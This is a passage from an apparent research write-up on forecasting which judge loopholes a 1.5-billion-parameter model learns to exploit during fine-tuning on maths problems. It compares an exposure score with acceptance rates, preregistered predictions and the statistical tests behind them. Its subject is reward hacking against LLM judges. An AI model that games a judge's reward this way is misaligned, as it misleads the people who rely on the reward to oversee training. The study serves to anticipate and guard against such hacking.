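The main test of exposure against acceptance rate gave a much smaller p-value than any of these counts. It used AUC, the measure from EleutherAI's attempt to forecast hacking, to assess how well each separated exploited from unexploited families across the 24 core runs. Exposure scored 0.974 and acceptance rate alone scored 0.937. The researchers resampled whole runs 10,000 times, keeping the number of runs from each judge fixed. Exposure scored higher every time, which gives a p-value below 0.0001.

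When they instead counted which score identified the first loophole in the 12 main runs with exploitation, the result was 6 to 0 (p = 0.031). Two of those six runs involved held-out judges, which the bootstrap did not include. On the core runs alone, the count is 4 to 0 (p = 0.125).

One reason for the difference is that AUC uses more of the data, since it covers all 336 combinations of a run and a family, including those in runs without exploitation. The acceptance rate gives a family the same score at a dose of 0.3% as at 4.0%, which lowers the acceptance rate's AUC even when neither family came first. How much it lowers the AUC depends on the doses the researchers chose. If they had given every family the same dose, exposure would have had a smaller advantage.

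Even if both methods used the same outcome, the bootstrap would give a smaller p-value than the exact test. In the 12 runs, exposure did better in six and tied in the other six. A resample of 12 runs removes the lead only if every draw is a tie, which has probability (1/2)¹², or 0.0002. Doubling this gives a p-value of 0.0005, 64 times smaller than the exact test's 0.031. The bootstrap only redraws the observed runs. The acceptance rate did better in none of them, so it can't come out ahead in any resample. The exact test allows for that possibility by treating each of the six untied runs as equally likely to have gone either way.

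Resampling single runs also ignores that runs share checkpoints, and resampling whole checkpoints would leave only three units. *Cluster-Robust Inference* cites simulations in which a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters rejected a true hypothesis of no effect far too often in some cases and far too rarely in others. The run count is therefore the safer summary for these checkpoints and judges, although it uses less information. Lyu and colleagues similarly relied on exact tests when a regression combining the two factors ran into separation.

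### Nine correct predictions out of ten

The researchers recorded predictions for ten runs before training began. Four of these runs repeated core runs with a rule blocking one family, to simulate patching that loophole. The other six were the runs with two added families. Using exposure, the researchers correctly predicted the first loophole in three of the four blocked runs and all six of the others. Using the acceptance rate alone, they would have been right in two of the ten runs, and using propensity alone, in six.

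If the runs were independent, nine out of ten would have an exact 95% interval of 55% to almost 100%. The four blocked runs are not fully independent of the main runs, because they repeated the same judges, seeds and doses. In two of them, the blocked family hadn't come first in the main run, and the same loophole came first again. The researchers left the blocked runs out of the combined tests to avoid counting one outcome twice.

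The researchers chose the other six to be clear cases. They trained a checkpoint only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest and if resampling the measurements left the prediction unchanged at least 90% of the time. They dropped one planned pair of families because its checkpoints didn't meet these criteria. This selection is fair because it was made before the results, and it makes a small number of runs more informative. But the success rate would probably be lower for models with two loopholes of similar exposure.

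The failed prediction revealed that the score did not account for how often the judge accepted ordinary responses. The predicted family had an acceptance rate of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of the model's ordinary responses. Using the loophole raised the acceptance rate by only four percentage points, so training barely reinforced it. A revised score subtracts the ordinary acceptance rate before multiplying by propensity. This explains why the family stayed rare, although the revised score still ranked the wrong family first in that run.

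Predictions of timing were also less successful than they first appear. From the main runs, the researchers estimated that a loophole with exposure x takes hold at about step

t = 281/x^1.03

All nine correctly predicted loopholes appeared within their 90% prediction intervals, but the intervals were wide. For an exposure of 3.33, the prediction was step 82, with an interval from 44 to 153. In all six runs with two added families, the loophole appeared early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. If early and late were equally likely, the probability that all six would fall on the same side is 0.031, so the formula seems biased for such runs.

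*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI conferences and journals do not require researchers to record predictions in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the low cost of AI experiments makes this problem worse, since a researcher can try many versions and report the best. It is responding to the objection that researchers can simply run such cheap experiments again. It recommends disclosing how many prompts and models the researchers tried in pilot tests.

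Software can hold researchers to a plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and the p-value that would count as success, and their program refused to run any experiment if the plan had changed. One part of the experiment failed five times. Before the last attempt, they recorded that another failure would count as missing data, and they kept to that rule.

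### Using the design with held-out environments

Pairing would work well in a transfer experiment where the comparison model trains in environments without the flaws. Researchers could train both models from the same checkpoint, repeat this with several checkpoints, and count how often the model trained in the exploitable environments hacks more than its partner in a held-out environment. As in the sign-flip test, at least six pairs would have to differ before the result could be significant.

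The researchers could also rotate exploit types across training mixes. With 12 types in three groups, each mix would include one group at a high dose and one at a low dose, and leave out the third. Every type would then be held out of one of the three mixes. If the researchers formed the groups at random, an exact test could use all 34,650 possible groupings. But a significant result from three training runs would apply only to those runs, so each mix would need several seeds.

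Recording a prediction for each held-out environment would cost almost nothing, and readers could then count the failures as well as the successes.

The exposure score would not work for held-out environments, because it predicts how many rewards a loophole will earn during training, and a held-out environment gives no rewards. Propensity and acceptance rate could help predict how often the original model hacks in a held-out environment, but not how much training elsewhere will change that rate. The predicted outcome would also have to be something other than which loophole comes first, because loopholes compete within one training run, whereas a model can hack in every held-out environment or in none.

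The evidence for the score also comes from a narrow setting: one model with 1.5 billion parameters, 300 training steps, maths problems with whole-number answers, and known loopholes. Larger models may find loopholes outside the 14 families. In the main runs, examples of loopholes replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would likely include by accident. Lyu and colleagues say this does not reproduce how loopholes arise naturally.

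The held-out judges extend the results only a little. An exposure threshold of 1.92, set from the core runs, correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with these judges. But there were only three judges, and the researchers chose ones that accepted at least one loophole about 10% of the time. They rejected a newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, because it accepted no loophole on more than 1.5% of problems.

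Compute and labor would be another obstacle. In the judge-loophole study, a main run took under five hours on average on one graphics processor, and adding a loophole family took little more than a short piece of text and a rule to detect it. A transfer study of a large model might be limited to a few runs, and a new held-out environment takes far more work to build.
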